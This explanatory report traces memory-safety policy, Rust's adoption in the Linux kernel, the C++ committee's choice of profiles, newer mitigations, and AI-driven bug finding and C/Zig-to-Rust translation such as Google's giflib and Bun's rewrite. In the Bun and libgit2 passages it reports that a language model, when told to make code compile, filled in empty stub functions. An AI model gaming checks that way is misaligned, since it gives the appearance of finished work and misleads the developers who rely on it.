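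The Atlantic Council had already promoted memory safety in *Buying down risk*, so it was not a neutral judge. BSA wasn't speaking for all of its members. Three months after BSA's paper came out, the US and allied agencies thanked Microsoft, a BSA member, for contributing to their guide on memory safety roadmaps.

BSA argued that it would go badly if governments were to "simply require" everyone to convert their code. DFRLab replied that nobody had proposed such a requirement. This is true of the official guidance, in which the agencies recommended starting with new and smaller projects.

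BSA argued more convincingly that converting old code would introduce other kinds of flaws. DFRLab challenged BSA to name any such class of flaw as large as memory safety, but BSA's argument doesn't depend on there being one large class. Firefox's rewrite had lost a privacy check, and participants in the Consumer Reports meeting expected rewriting to cause a temporary increase in logic errors. Rewriting is still often worthwhile because memory flaws tend to be more severe, but BSA was right to count the new flaws against it.

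BSA also suggested that many companies had already dealt with the risk by scanning their code and applying mitigations. DFRLab pointed out that Google, Apple and Microsoft had spent heavily on these methods and still traced about two thirds of their flaws to memory errors. Smaller companies probably did no better. Mitigations may have made those flaws harder to exploit, but they are unlikely to have solved most of the problem.

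BSA and DFRLab also disagreed about skills. BSA wrote that many developers had no training or experience in memory-safe languages, and DFRLab answered that the most popular languages, such as Python, JavaScript and Java, are all memory-safe. Both statements can be true, but most of the software that is still unsafe needs Rust or a similar language, and DFRLab conceded that few engineers were experts in Rust.

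BSA said that customers might be slow to install the converted software. DFRLab objected that this would be an argument against security updates in general. BSA's concern is valid, but in one real case the disruption was small. When the maintainers of a popular Python encryption library moved some of its code from C to Rust, users complained because they suddenly needed tools for another language. Consumer Reports describes about two weeks of frustration, after which things went much more smoothly. The maintainers did not get the same complaints when they added Rust to a second library, and the new code was ten times faster.

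BSA had a stronger argument when it said that some companies should do other things first. CISA and the FBI's list of bad practices includes default passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. A company that ships every device with the same password should surely fix that before it trains its developers in Rust. DFRLab didn't deny that other measures might be better in some cases, but it wanted figures. BSA had provided none, though its members were in the best position to collect them.

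BSA expected companies to get more security for the same money by writing new programs in memory-safe languages than by converting existing ones. DFRLab replied that some existing programs are so important and widely used that rewriting them is worth more than writing new ones in a safe language.

Android's later results mostly support BSA here, since its memory flaws fell sharply while most of the old code stayed in place. But waiting works much less well for software like OpenSSL, where flaws last longer. DFRLab's argument is strongest for a few old libraries that much of the internet relies on to handle untrusted data.

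In practice, the agencies and BSA were never far apart, since both wanted companies to start with new code and choose carefully what to rewrite. They differed more on whether companies should have to explain their decisions publicly. BSA's warning about limited resources applies to almost any proposal, and publishing a roadmap with dates would at least require a company to say how it had decided to use those resources.

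### Laws with penalties

The European Union instead adopted a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024. It applies to most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, but excludes some that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product must report it within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, manufacturers must also assess the security risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Companies that break the central rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

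The Act doesn't mention memory safety or require any programming language, but it does require manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can get into a product and to use appropriate techniques that reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. Stack canaries and address randomisation are techniques of this kind. A product written in C could therefore probably comply, as long as its manufacturer used the usual mitigations and fixed flaws when it learned of them. The ban on known exploitable flaws doesn't cover a buffer overflow that nobody has found.

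The pressure to switch languages is indirect. tamnd's *Industry, Policy, and Deployment Data* calls it implicit. A manufacturer that has to report exploited flaws within a day and supply free updates for years will pay more for each memory flaw than before. The effect will depend on how many serious flaws its products have and how strictly national authorities enforce the rules. US guidance is more specific about the remedy, but a company loses nothing directly by ignoring it.

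The EU also revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to make clear that it covers software. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Weak security can make a product defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update. Courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the harm in question, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could make a case easier to win.

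The Directive doesn't mention memory safety either. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would probably be hard to argue about a buffer overflow, a kind of flaw engineers have known about since 1972. But a court would still have to decide whether a particular overflow made the product less safe than people were entitled to expect.

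The Directive also covers only some of the harm that memory flaws cause. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Businesses can't claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for a breach of privacy alone. According to Fozi, the NSA and CISA's June 2025 guide links Heartbleed to the theft of millions of hospital patient records. Most of those patients would have no claim unless the theft had made them ill or caused other damage that the Directive covers, though they might have one under data protection law.

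The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so European courts have not yet decided whether a memory flaw makes software defective under it.

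## 2020 to 2026: the Linux kernel, C++ and cheaper alternatives to switching

The US and allied agencies addressed their request for roadmaps to senior executives, but Linux has none. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and shares it among programs. It runs on about 4 billion Android devices and more than 100 million servers. In one nine-week development cycle, 1,918 people contributed changes and 203 companies supported the work, according to figures quoted in *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025). Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, has the final say, but around 1,800 maintainers normally decide which changes go into their parts of the kernel. Many of them have written C for decades.

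### An experiment that could be undone

Kernel developers tried C++ in the 1990s and rejected it. Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* calls Rust the first serious attempt since then to add another language. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* traces the idea to a 2019 conference talk by Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas, who attributed about two thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities to memory errors. The Rust for Linux project began in 2020, and its leader, Miguel Ojeda, sent a full proposal to the kernel's mailing list in April 2021.

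In a passage of the proposal reproduced in HUP's *A second language in the kernel*, a post on a Hungarian Unix site, the project's developers accepted that a second language might divide people's efforts and would require contributors to know more. If the kernel later dropped Rust, any part written in it would be much harder to replace. They therefore planned to use Rust for drivers, which operate particular devices, and for similar "leaf" modules that the rest of the kernel does not depend on. They did not intend to rewrite the kernel's core.

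Torvalds accepted the first Rust code in October 2022, for Linux 6.1, explicitly as an experiment. LinuxBot's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment* quotes the condition that developers would remove Rust if things did not go well. The option to remove it made it easier for sceptics to agree. The first Rust drivers followed in December 2023, and according to Wikipedia's *Rust for Linux*, progress was slower than Torvalds had hoped.

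### What Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman expected Rust to prevent

Torvalds never expected Rust alone to make the kernel safe. In September 2022, shortly before accepting Rust into the kernel, he told a Rust developer on the mailing list that the language's safety was not an absolute guarantee. He was especially worried about how Rust programs fail. A Rust program that uses a bad array index normally stops, which is reasonable for an application. But if the kernel stops, so does the whole machine, and the records needed to explain the fault may be lost. Torvalds wanted Rust code in the kernel to report errors and keep running wherever it could.

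This objection applies to run-time checks and much less to Rust's ownership rules, which the compiler enforces before the kernel ever runs.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, was more enthusiastic. In February 2025, he wrote that he had seen almost every kernel bug fix and security issue for over 15 years, and that most of the bugs, by number if not by severity, came from "stupid little corner cases in C that are totally gone in Rust". His examples were simple memory overwrites (though Rust would not catch all of them), use-after-free errors, mistakes in cleaning up after a failure, and forgotten checks for error values. Without these, he wrote, maintainers would have more time for logic errors and race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which parts of the program run.

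Some of these mistakes have nothing to do with memory. For example, Rust's compiler warns a programmer who ignores a possible error, while C compilers usually don't. Kroah-Hartman therefore expected more from Rust than memory safety, although he relied on long experience and did not publish a count.

In December 2025, the kernel team published the first CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, for the kernel's Rust code. The flaw was in Binder, the driver that carries messages between Android programs. Binder kept some items in a doubly linked list, the structure that does not fit Rust's ownership rules, and removed them in an `unsafe` block. In a comment, the developers justified the block on the grounds that each item was either in that list or in no list. But another function moved items into a temporary list and then released the lock that kept other threads out. Two threads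 could then change the same pointers at once, and the known result was a crash.

Kroah-Hartman pointed out that the team had published 159 CVE entries for C code on the same day, but the kernel had over 500 times as much C as Rust. One flaw in the 36,000 lines of Rust in Linux 6.18 works out to 28 per million lines, compared with the 0.2 that Google calculated for Android. The two rates are not comparable, because the kernel team gives a CVE number to almost any bug that could affect security, and a single flaw is weak evidence about either rate.

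### The maintainers' objections

Techzine's *Rust enters the Linux kernel but its adoption is leveling off* reports two practical objections. The first is that fewer contributors know Rust than C, so fewer can fix bugs in Rust code. The second is that Rust drivers call the kernel's C functions through bindings, code that describes those functions in a form Rust's compiler can use. Kernel developers often change the kernel's internal functions, which can break the bindings, and C maintainers feared that they would have to repair them.

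The argument became heated at a conference in May 2024, when Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the project's main developers, presented Rust bindings for file systems. Ted Ts'o, a veteran file system maintainer, replied that the Rust developers were not going to force everyone to learn Rust. He said he would keep improving the C code, and if that broke the bindings, other people would have to fix them. Almeida Filho left the project in August, saying he no longer had the energy to respond to "nontechnical nonsense".

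A bigger dispute followed in January 2025. Rust developers proposed shared bindings for the C code that lets devices transfer data directly to and from memory. Without them, each driver would need its own. The developers put the bindings in a separate directory and offered to maintain them, but Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the C code, rejected the proposal. He compared the spread of a second language through the kernel to a cancer, and thought it would make Linux impossible to maintain.

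Hector Martin, who led the effort to run Linux on Apple's computers, took the dispute to social media. He defended this on the kernel's mailing list, writing, "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does" (quoted in Ronacher, 2025, *Seeking Purity*). Torvalds replied that Martin might be the problem. Martin resigned as a kernel maintainer in February, and soon afterwards as leader of the Apple project.

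Torvalds then ruled that maintainers did not have to learn Rust or accept it in their own code, but that those who ignored it could not decide how Rust code elsewhere used their functions. Hellwig stepped down as maintainer of the disputed code within days.

Under this rule, Rust developers do most of the work of switching, and C maintainers lose their veto. If Torvalds had stated the rule clearly in 2022, he might have prevented much of the conflict.

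Ronacher, whose favourite language is probably Rust, thinks its supporters made matters worse by treating memory safety as a test of purity. Many kernel developers had their own ways of writing careful C, and they resented the suggestion that their work was inherently flawed. Ronacher had seen something similar when Python moved from version 2 to 3. At first, many people rejected writing code that worked with both versions because they wanted everyone to switch. The transition took about a decade and succeeded only after a messy period of supporting both.

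The maintainers also had some reason to be suspicious. In 2021 the project had limited Rust to drivers and leaf modules "at least for the foreseeable future". At a conference in February 2025, Ojeda said the goal had always been to make Rust the kernel's second main language, and not only for drivers. The two statements are compatible, but a maintainer who had agreed to a small experiment could reasonably feel that it had grown.

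### Permanent, but still under half a percent

At their annual summit in December 2025, the maintainers declared the experiment a success. Ojeda's patch *rust: conclude the Rust experiment* removed the warning that Rust was not ready for production use. The warning was already out of date, because millions of Android devices were running Rust. Ojeda hoped the decision would persuade companies to give their kernel developers time to learn the language. According to daily.dev's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment*, the graphics maintainers planned to require Rust for new drivers within a year. Linux 7.0, the first version without the experimental label, came out in April 2026. Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026) notes that developers still used Rust mostly for new drivers.

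Little of the Linux kernel is written in Rust. In June 2026, sk ran a standard counting tool on the test version of Linux 7.2 and found 114,347 lines of Rust among 30.5 million lines of code, or 0.37% (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*).

Even this figure overstates Rust's progress in one respect, because much of the code was written outside the kernel project. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, a discussion that jhoblitt (2026) started on the news site LWN, an editor counted 36,077 lines of Rust in version 6.18 and 89,286 in 6.19. Most of the increase was a single imported library, which the kernel's developers use to generate repetitive code.

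Growth is a better guide than the total. Ojeda found that the kernel's Rust, excluding imported code, had more than quadrupled in a year. Between versions 6.17 and 6.18, before the big import, Rust grew by about 13,000 lines and C by about 90,000, excluding C's header files, so Rust made up about one in eight of the added lines. In Android, memory-safe languages together made up more than half of the lines developers added by 2022.

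Line counts also exaggerate how much C people are writing. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) puts the kernel at 31.4 million lines of code on 1 November. It had grown since June by about eight times as many lines as all the Rust it contained in June. Some of that growth was bulk data. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage and more* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that definitions for AMD's graphics chips, and the code that came with them, made up about a third of the changes in the first test version.

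Rust has not reached the core of the kernel, partly because its usual compiler relies on LLVM, which does not support every processor that Linux runs on. The older GCC compiler supports more of them. If developers rewrote an essential part of the kernel in Rust without keeping a C version, Linux would stop working on the processors that only GCC supports. Two projects are trying to compile Rust with GCC, and Ojeda hoped that at least one would be ready for a major type of processor in 2026 or 2027.

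### The C++ committee chooses profiles

Linux developers added a second language and left C unchanged, while the C++ community discussed changing C++ itself. The C++ standards committee, made up largely of people from companies that use the language, had two competing plans.

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, proposed "profiles", which are named sets of restrictions that a programmer can switch on for a piece of code. A profile for bounds, for example, would forbid arithmetic on raw pointers and add run-time checks to array accesses. Programmers could adopt one profile at a time and exempt lines they could not easily change. In February 2025, Stroustrup urged the committee to act quickly because of what he called "unprecedented, serious attacks on C++", by which he partly meant the governments' warnings.

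Sean Baxter and Christian Mazakas published the rival plan, Safe C++, in September 2024. It brought Rust's ownership and borrowing rules into C++. Programmers would mark functions as safe, and a safe function could call an unsafe one only from a block marked unsafe. Existing C++ libraries expose pointers in ways the compiler could not check under the new rules, so Safe C++ also needed a second standard library. Baxter had built a working compiler for it.

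The main technical dispute was about lifetimes. Rust programmers sometimes have to state which reference a function's result depends on. Stroustrup and his allies hoped that a profile could infer this from ordinary C++ with few extra annotations. Baxter argued that the information isn't in the source code, so a profile would have to either miss real errors or reject a lot of correct code.

In November 2024, the committee's safety group voted on which plan to prioritise. Nineteen members chose profiles, nine chose Safe C++, eleven wanted both and six were neutral. The committee's language designers also adopted a principle against any "safe" marking that lets a function call only other safe functions. A programmer who marked one function would then have to mark or wrap everything it calls, which could come close to a rewrite in a program with millions of lines of old C++.

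Commenters on *Comparing Rust to Carbon* (Alden, 2025) argued over this choice. One argued that safety can't be guaranteed without the rule the committee had rejected, since a checked function is not safe if it can freely call an unchecked one. Another pointed out that if calling old code became as awkward as it is in Rust, C++ programmers would find out how to switch the profiles off. Both seem right. The committee chose a plan that is easier to adopt in old code and gave up the strong guarantee.

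Baxter stopped working on Safe C++ in 2025 and conceded that profiles had won the argument. But profiles were not ready, and the committee left them out of the next standard, C++26. The committee did add a hardened version of the standard library, with bounds checks that programmers can switch on.

Chandler Carruth, who works on programming languages at Google, told a Rust conference in 2025 that the C++ committee would probably never make existing C++ memory-safe. But Carruth doubted that Rust could soon replace C++ code that is closely connected to other C++ code. Carruth gave the example of a function, adapted from Google's version of OpenSSL, BoringSSL, that encrypts data from an input buffer into an output buffer. The two buffers may be entirely separate or exactly the same. Rust's borrowing rule forbids the second case, so a Rust version needs two functions, and engineers must redesign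 the code while they translate it.

Carruth's answer is Carbon, an experimental language that programmers could adopt one C++ file at a time. They would first translate the code as it stood and fix the unsafe parts later. Carbon was not yet usable in 2025.

### Four ways to protect code that stays in C or C++

Owners of old code do not have to wait for the committee. Four newer protections go beyond the mitigations of the 2000s, and they differ mainly in who has to do the work:

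| Protection | What it requires | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Recompiling with a setting switched on | Overflows in the library's own data structures | 0.30% more computing at Google |
| Fil-C | Recompiling the program and all its libraries | Overflows and use-after-free errors | Programs can run several times slower |
| Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement | A new phone | Most overflows and use-after-free errors, some only by chance | Space on the chip |
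| CHERI | New processors, recompiling and a few edits | Overflows, and use-after-free errors with extra machinery | Larger pointers and a new kind of chip |

The hardened library is the simplest alternative. C++ programmers often keep lists in a structure called a vector, which already stores its length. The hardened library compares an index with that length, which the ordinary library doesn't do. Google's engineers switched it on across hundreds of millions of lines of code, and crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by about 30%. The library cannot check raw pointers, and it does little about use-after-free errors.

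Filip Pizlo's Fil-C is a compiler that gives C and C++ programs the full protection that SoftBound and CETS aimed for. It keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may access, stored apart from the pointer so that the program's data layout does not change. A garbage collector handles freed memory. A program that breaks the memory-safety rules stops running.

Sarnacki (*Memory Safety Absolutists*, 2026) thinks many everyday programs could run a few times slower without anyone noticing. The bigger obstacle for some projects is that programs compiled with Fil-C can't use libraries compiled in the ordinary way. Fil-C also turns flaws into crashes without removing them, so an attacker who can crash a service at will can keep it offline.

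Pizlo and the creator of Zig, another low-level language, have both called Rust unsafe because of its `unsafe` blocks. Sarnacki responds by posing a choice between preventing 99.9% of memory errors in every program, as with Rust, and preventing all of them in 90% of programs, as with Fil-C. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off well. Programs that can't tolerate Fil-C's garbage collector often suit Rust, so the two tools mostly serve different software.

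Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It builds on memory tagging, a feature that the chip designer Arm had developed earlier:

1. When a program reserves a block of memory, the system gives the block one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in unused bits of the pointer.
2. At every access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag, and stops the program if they differ.
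3. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails.
4. When the program frees a block, the system changes the block's tag, so the old pointer no longer matches.

With only 16 tags, an old pointer's tag may match the memory's current tag by chance after the system has reused that memory several times. If the tags are random, the chance is about one in 16, and an attack that needs two such matches succeeds about once in 256 attempts. Each failed attempt crashes the program and may alert the defenders. Tagging doesn't detect overflows within a single block of memory.

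Watson and colleagues class memory tagging as a probabilistic mitigation, because attackers may guess the tags or find a way to read them. Apple added defences against reading the tags, and keeps the protection on for the kernel and more than 70 other system programs. Its engineers tried to rebuild several past iPhone attacks and could not get any of them to work from start to finish. That is a good sign, but Apple was testing its own product against attacks designed for older phones.

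CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI, gives a firmer guarantee. It doubles the size of each pointer to make room for its bounds and permissions, which the processor checks at every access. A hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working, so attackers can't forge pointers. To guard against use-after-free errors, the system doesn't reuse freed memory until it has searched for old pointers to it and disabled them.

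CHERI would require programmers to change little of their code. In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), Watson, Laurie and Richardson adapted about six million lines of C and C++ by changing only 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. But Watson and colleagues say that chip makers have little reason to build CHERI processors until customers want them, and customers can't use the protection until the processors exist. Arm has made a test version for researchers. Microsoft's design for small devices seemed closest to the market, and Watson and colleagues expected products with CHERI to ship as early as 2026.

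### Does partial protection help or delay the full remedy?

One view is that easy-to-adopt protections reduce harm sooner because they also protect software already in use. In the model of Android's flaws above, writing most new code in a safe language took about four years to halve the number of flaws. A protection that made half of the flaws useless to attackers would reduce risk by the same amount as soon as people switched it on. Using both would reduce risk by three quarters in four years.

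Several facts support this view. Google's hardened library found over 1,000 bugs in code that nobody was going to rewrite soon. At Microsoft, the number of exploited flaws fell while known flaws rose, and Miller attributed the fall largely to mitigations. Android's one near-miss in Rust was unexploitable because of Android's hardened allocator, so these protections help even code written in a safe language.

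The model assumes that attackers don't adapt, which makes partial protection look more effective than it is. If half of the flaws become unusable, skilled attackers will look for the other half, as they did after stack canaries and address randomisation were introduced.

The opposing view is that partial protection makes it easier to put off the full remedy. Watson and colleagues suggest that a vendor may pick a weaker and cheaper mitigation because it can't judge how much more protection a stronger one would give. Customers can't easily tell the difference either, so they don't reward the vendor that does more. Watson and colleagues compare the large market for security add-ons to the kits that drivers bought to fix badly designed cars before regulators required safer ones.

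There is some evidence that people use mitigations as a reason not to switch. BSA argued in 2023 that many companies had already dealt with the risk through mitigations. The C++ committee preferred the plan that required less of programmers, and it had the hardened library ready for C++26.

Chromium's experience shows how this could happen. Its engineers became interested in safer languages partly because sandboxing had come to use so much computing power and memory. Memory tagging on a new phone requires almost no work from programmers, so it doesn't create the same pressure to change languages.

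The long reliance on mitigations before 2015 is weaker evidence than it looks that mitigations delay full remedies, because low-level software had no practical full remedy at the time.

Since then, the companies with the strongest mitigations have also done the most to replace unsafe languages. Google hardened its C++ while moving Android to Rust, Apple created both Swift and its own form of memory tagging, and Microsoft has backed both Rust and CHERI. These companies are rich and face unusually capable attackers, so smaller ones may behave differently. But their record suggests that partial protection doesn't have to stop a company from switching, at least when it keeps learning how many memory flaws remain.

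The risk of delay is probably greatest where nobody counts the flaws that remain. A company that switches on a hardened library but still writes new code in C++ will keep adding flaws that the library can't catch, and its customers will have no way to know. A company that already writes its new code in a safe language has little reason to leave its old code unprotected, since that code may stay in use for decades unless rewriting becomes much cheaper.

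## 2025 and 2026: AI finds memory bugs and rewrites old code

By 2026, language models had made old C code riskier to keep by finding flaws that people and automated tests had missed for years. They had also made it cheaper to replace, because they could translate whole programs into Rust within weeks.

### A surge in reported flaws

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has barely changed, so the number they exploit has presumably grown too.

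Google's early successes combined AI with fuzzing. Fuzzing a library requires a small program that passes random inputs to it, and Google had language models write or improve these programs. Google (2024) reported finding 26 new flaws this way in open-source projects, including one in OpenSSL.

Newer models can also find flaws by reading code. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs*, a blog post by the software vendor Curtail, explains that an attacker can trigger the error by cutting a video frame into exactly 65,536 slices. One slice's number then matches a value that the decoder uses as a marker, and the decoder writes past its buffer. More than five million automated tests had missed the error, probably because random inputs almost never have exactly that many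 slices.

The Linux kernel's security team used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to a comment by team member wtarreau on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). That rose to about ten a week over the following year, but the extra reports were worthless AI output. By March 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day, most of them now correct, and had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

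wtarreau hoped that people were clearing a backlog, because they seemed to be reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. The model of Android's flaws above gives an idea of how that would look. It had 452 undiscovered flaws, with programmers adding 100 a year and people finding 100 a year. If AI cut the average lifetime of a flaw from four years to one, people would find 286 in the first year, 168 in the second and 125 in the third. The number would eventually return to 100 a year, because programmers would still be adding that many, but only about 158 would be hidden at any time.

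This is good news if the people who find the flaws report them. Some commenters on LWN pointed out that developers can run the same models before they release their software. Others expected that many small projects would lack the time or desire to do so, and that criminals would use the models anyway. AI may also weaken mitigations, which work partly by requiring attackers to have rare skills. The blog post they were discussing predicts that AI agents will soon get through several layers of sandboxing, because each layer is another problem of the same kind.

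Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI-found flaws are memory errors and how many are logic errors. One clue comes from curl, a C program and library that transfers data over the internet. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whether or not AI found them, and that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them (17.3%).

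This is far below the 70% that Microsoft and Chromium reported. curl's unusually thorough testing may already have removed many of its memory errors. Models that read code may also find logic errors that fuzzing misses, which would lower the share of memory errors.

But curl may not be typical. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) quotes an estimate by Greg Kroah-Hartman that Rust would have prevented 80% of the Linux kernel's past CVEs. He counts everything Rust catches, including forgotten error checks, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the benefit of switching still seems to vary a lot between programs.

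### Automatic translation from C

Rewriting code by hand cost an estimated $1,000 a line, which was too expensive for most organisations. Dan Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, told Hurley (2024) that organisations "simply can't afford to pay enough people" to rewrite all their old code.

DARPA launched Wallach's programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), in July 2024. It thought that recent progress in language models might make translation on this scale possible (DARPA, 2024). According to *Translating All C to Rust*, DARPA wants the translated code to be as good as a skilled Rust programmer's, and pays MIT Lincoln Laboratory to test the translation tools. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that DARPA also awarded $5 million to a team from four universities to build such tools.

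An older tool, C2Rust, already translated C into Rust using fixed rules. Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025) note in *C2SaferRust* that C2Rust's output behaves like the original but relies heavily on unsafe code. C code doesn't state which part of a program owns a block of memory, so a rule-based tool has to keep most pointers raw. Language models can often guess the owner from how the program uses the memory, but they make mistakes.

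In early 2025, AI models often failed to translate C programs into Rust. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson 2025) cites a test on 100 C projects in which the best model translated 15% successfully at the first attempt, and 37% when it could repair its errors.

By August 2026, Intel's team in TRACTOR was doing much better. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a tool that works in small steps:

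1. Ordinary software analyses the C code and puts its functions and data structures in order, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
2. A language model translates one of them at a time. It sees the relevant Rust code so far and examples of how the C program uses that piece.
3. The Rust compiler checks the result, with a setting that forbids `unsafe` blocks. If the code doesn't compile, the model tries again.
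4. A thin layer of code lets the remaining C call the new Rust, so the tool can run the program's tests on the mixture. If a test fails, the model translates that piece again.

The tool correctly translated 75 of 80 test projects with one model and 70 with another. Each project had at most 3,000 lines and came with tests written by experts. The earlier test used different projects and rules, so comparing the two tests doesn't give an exact measure of how much the models improved. DARPA does not seem to have published results for all the TRACTOR teams.

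Intel's team also tried translating a much larger program, a command-line example for the libgit2 library with about 112,000 lines of C, this time deliberately leaving out the tests. The translation compiled without any `unsafe` blocks, but some commands crashed immediately. In one place, the Rust code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which is memory-safe but gives the wrong answer. The model had also left some functions empty.

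A developer working with another model needed about eight hours to get the project's benchmark script running without crashes. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) found that when a different tool's translations failed some tests, developers needed four and a half hours on average to complete them.

The Rust compiler can therefore check an AI translation for memory safety, but only tests or people can check that the program still works correctly. Many old C libraries have poor tests. In another experiment by Intel's team, a model wrote tests for 68 libraries at about $13 per library. The tests covered 88% of the code's branches on average and were as useful for guiding translations as the experts' tests.

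### Google's GIF decoder

Google used its Gemini model to replace giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that decodes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* gives the prevention of memory flaws as the reason. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the work:

1. Gemini translated the C code into Rust. The new version kept the original's function definitions, so that existing C programs could call it in the same way.
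2. Engineers corrected the parts that Gemini got wrong. These mostly concerned ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C code exchange pointers.
3. Both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the images had to match bit for bit. Gemini helped to fix the differences.
4. A fuzzer ran 200 million tests over six days to look for differences on unusual or damaged files.

The fuzzer found two faults in the original C code. The decompression code mishandled a rare case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write outside a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as a vulnerability, but Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version.

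The new library was about as fast as the old one. It also let Google remove the sandbox around image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that the translation still needed human oversight.

giflib was a good candidate for this method. It is small, it does one well-defined job, and Google has no shortage of GIFs. Comparing two versions is much harder for a program whose output depends on the network or on what a user clicks. The comparison also can't reveal a logic error that both versions share.

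### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, was a much larger test. Its developers had written it in Zig, which, like C, requires programmers to free memory themselves. They fuzzed it around the clock and tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors, but use-after-free errors kept appearing.

In May 2026, the creator of Bun moved Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026), the main account of the work, comes from an employee of the company that sells the model.

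The model first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and worked out a lifetime for every pointer stored in the program's data structures. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them.

The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to make the code compile, the model at first replaced some functions with empty ones, as had happened with libgit2. Bun's creator then changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds.

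The project could check the result because its tests were in TypeScript and ran unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Bun's creator merged the code once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

The tests still missed some mistakes. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a check called `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets. The model translated it as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds, so a step that updated web pages during development stopped running.

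Another fault came from an old bug in the Zig version. It could write one place past the end of a list, but only if the list was enormous. The translation accidentally made the size limit much smaller, and real projects began to reach it. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could corrupt memory.

But the new version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version, and ran 2 to 5% faster. Anthropic began shipping it in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by inspecting the program.

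About 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks in July, the same share as in Android. But Android's developers wrote and reviewed their blocks one at a time, while Bun's came from closely copying a Zig program. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the project produced with AI in May, counted 13,365 blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. It also listed functions marked as safe that could still cause memory errors. Bun had become much safer in 11 days, but getting the full benefit of Rust would take longer. It also still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including the one that runs JavaScript.

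### What a rewrite costs now

Some people want to use AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries. The Great Refactor, a proposal described in daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, would convert 100 million lines of code by 2030 for $100 million. Individual programmers have also started. Stenberg found two Rust versions of curl in 2026, and the makers of one said they had spent $8,600 on it.

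| Rewrite | Lines of old code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate, by hand | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor (planned) | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| A Rust version of curl | 185,000 | $8,600 | $0.05 |
| libgit2 example (needed repairs) | 112,000 | about $2,500 | $0.02 |

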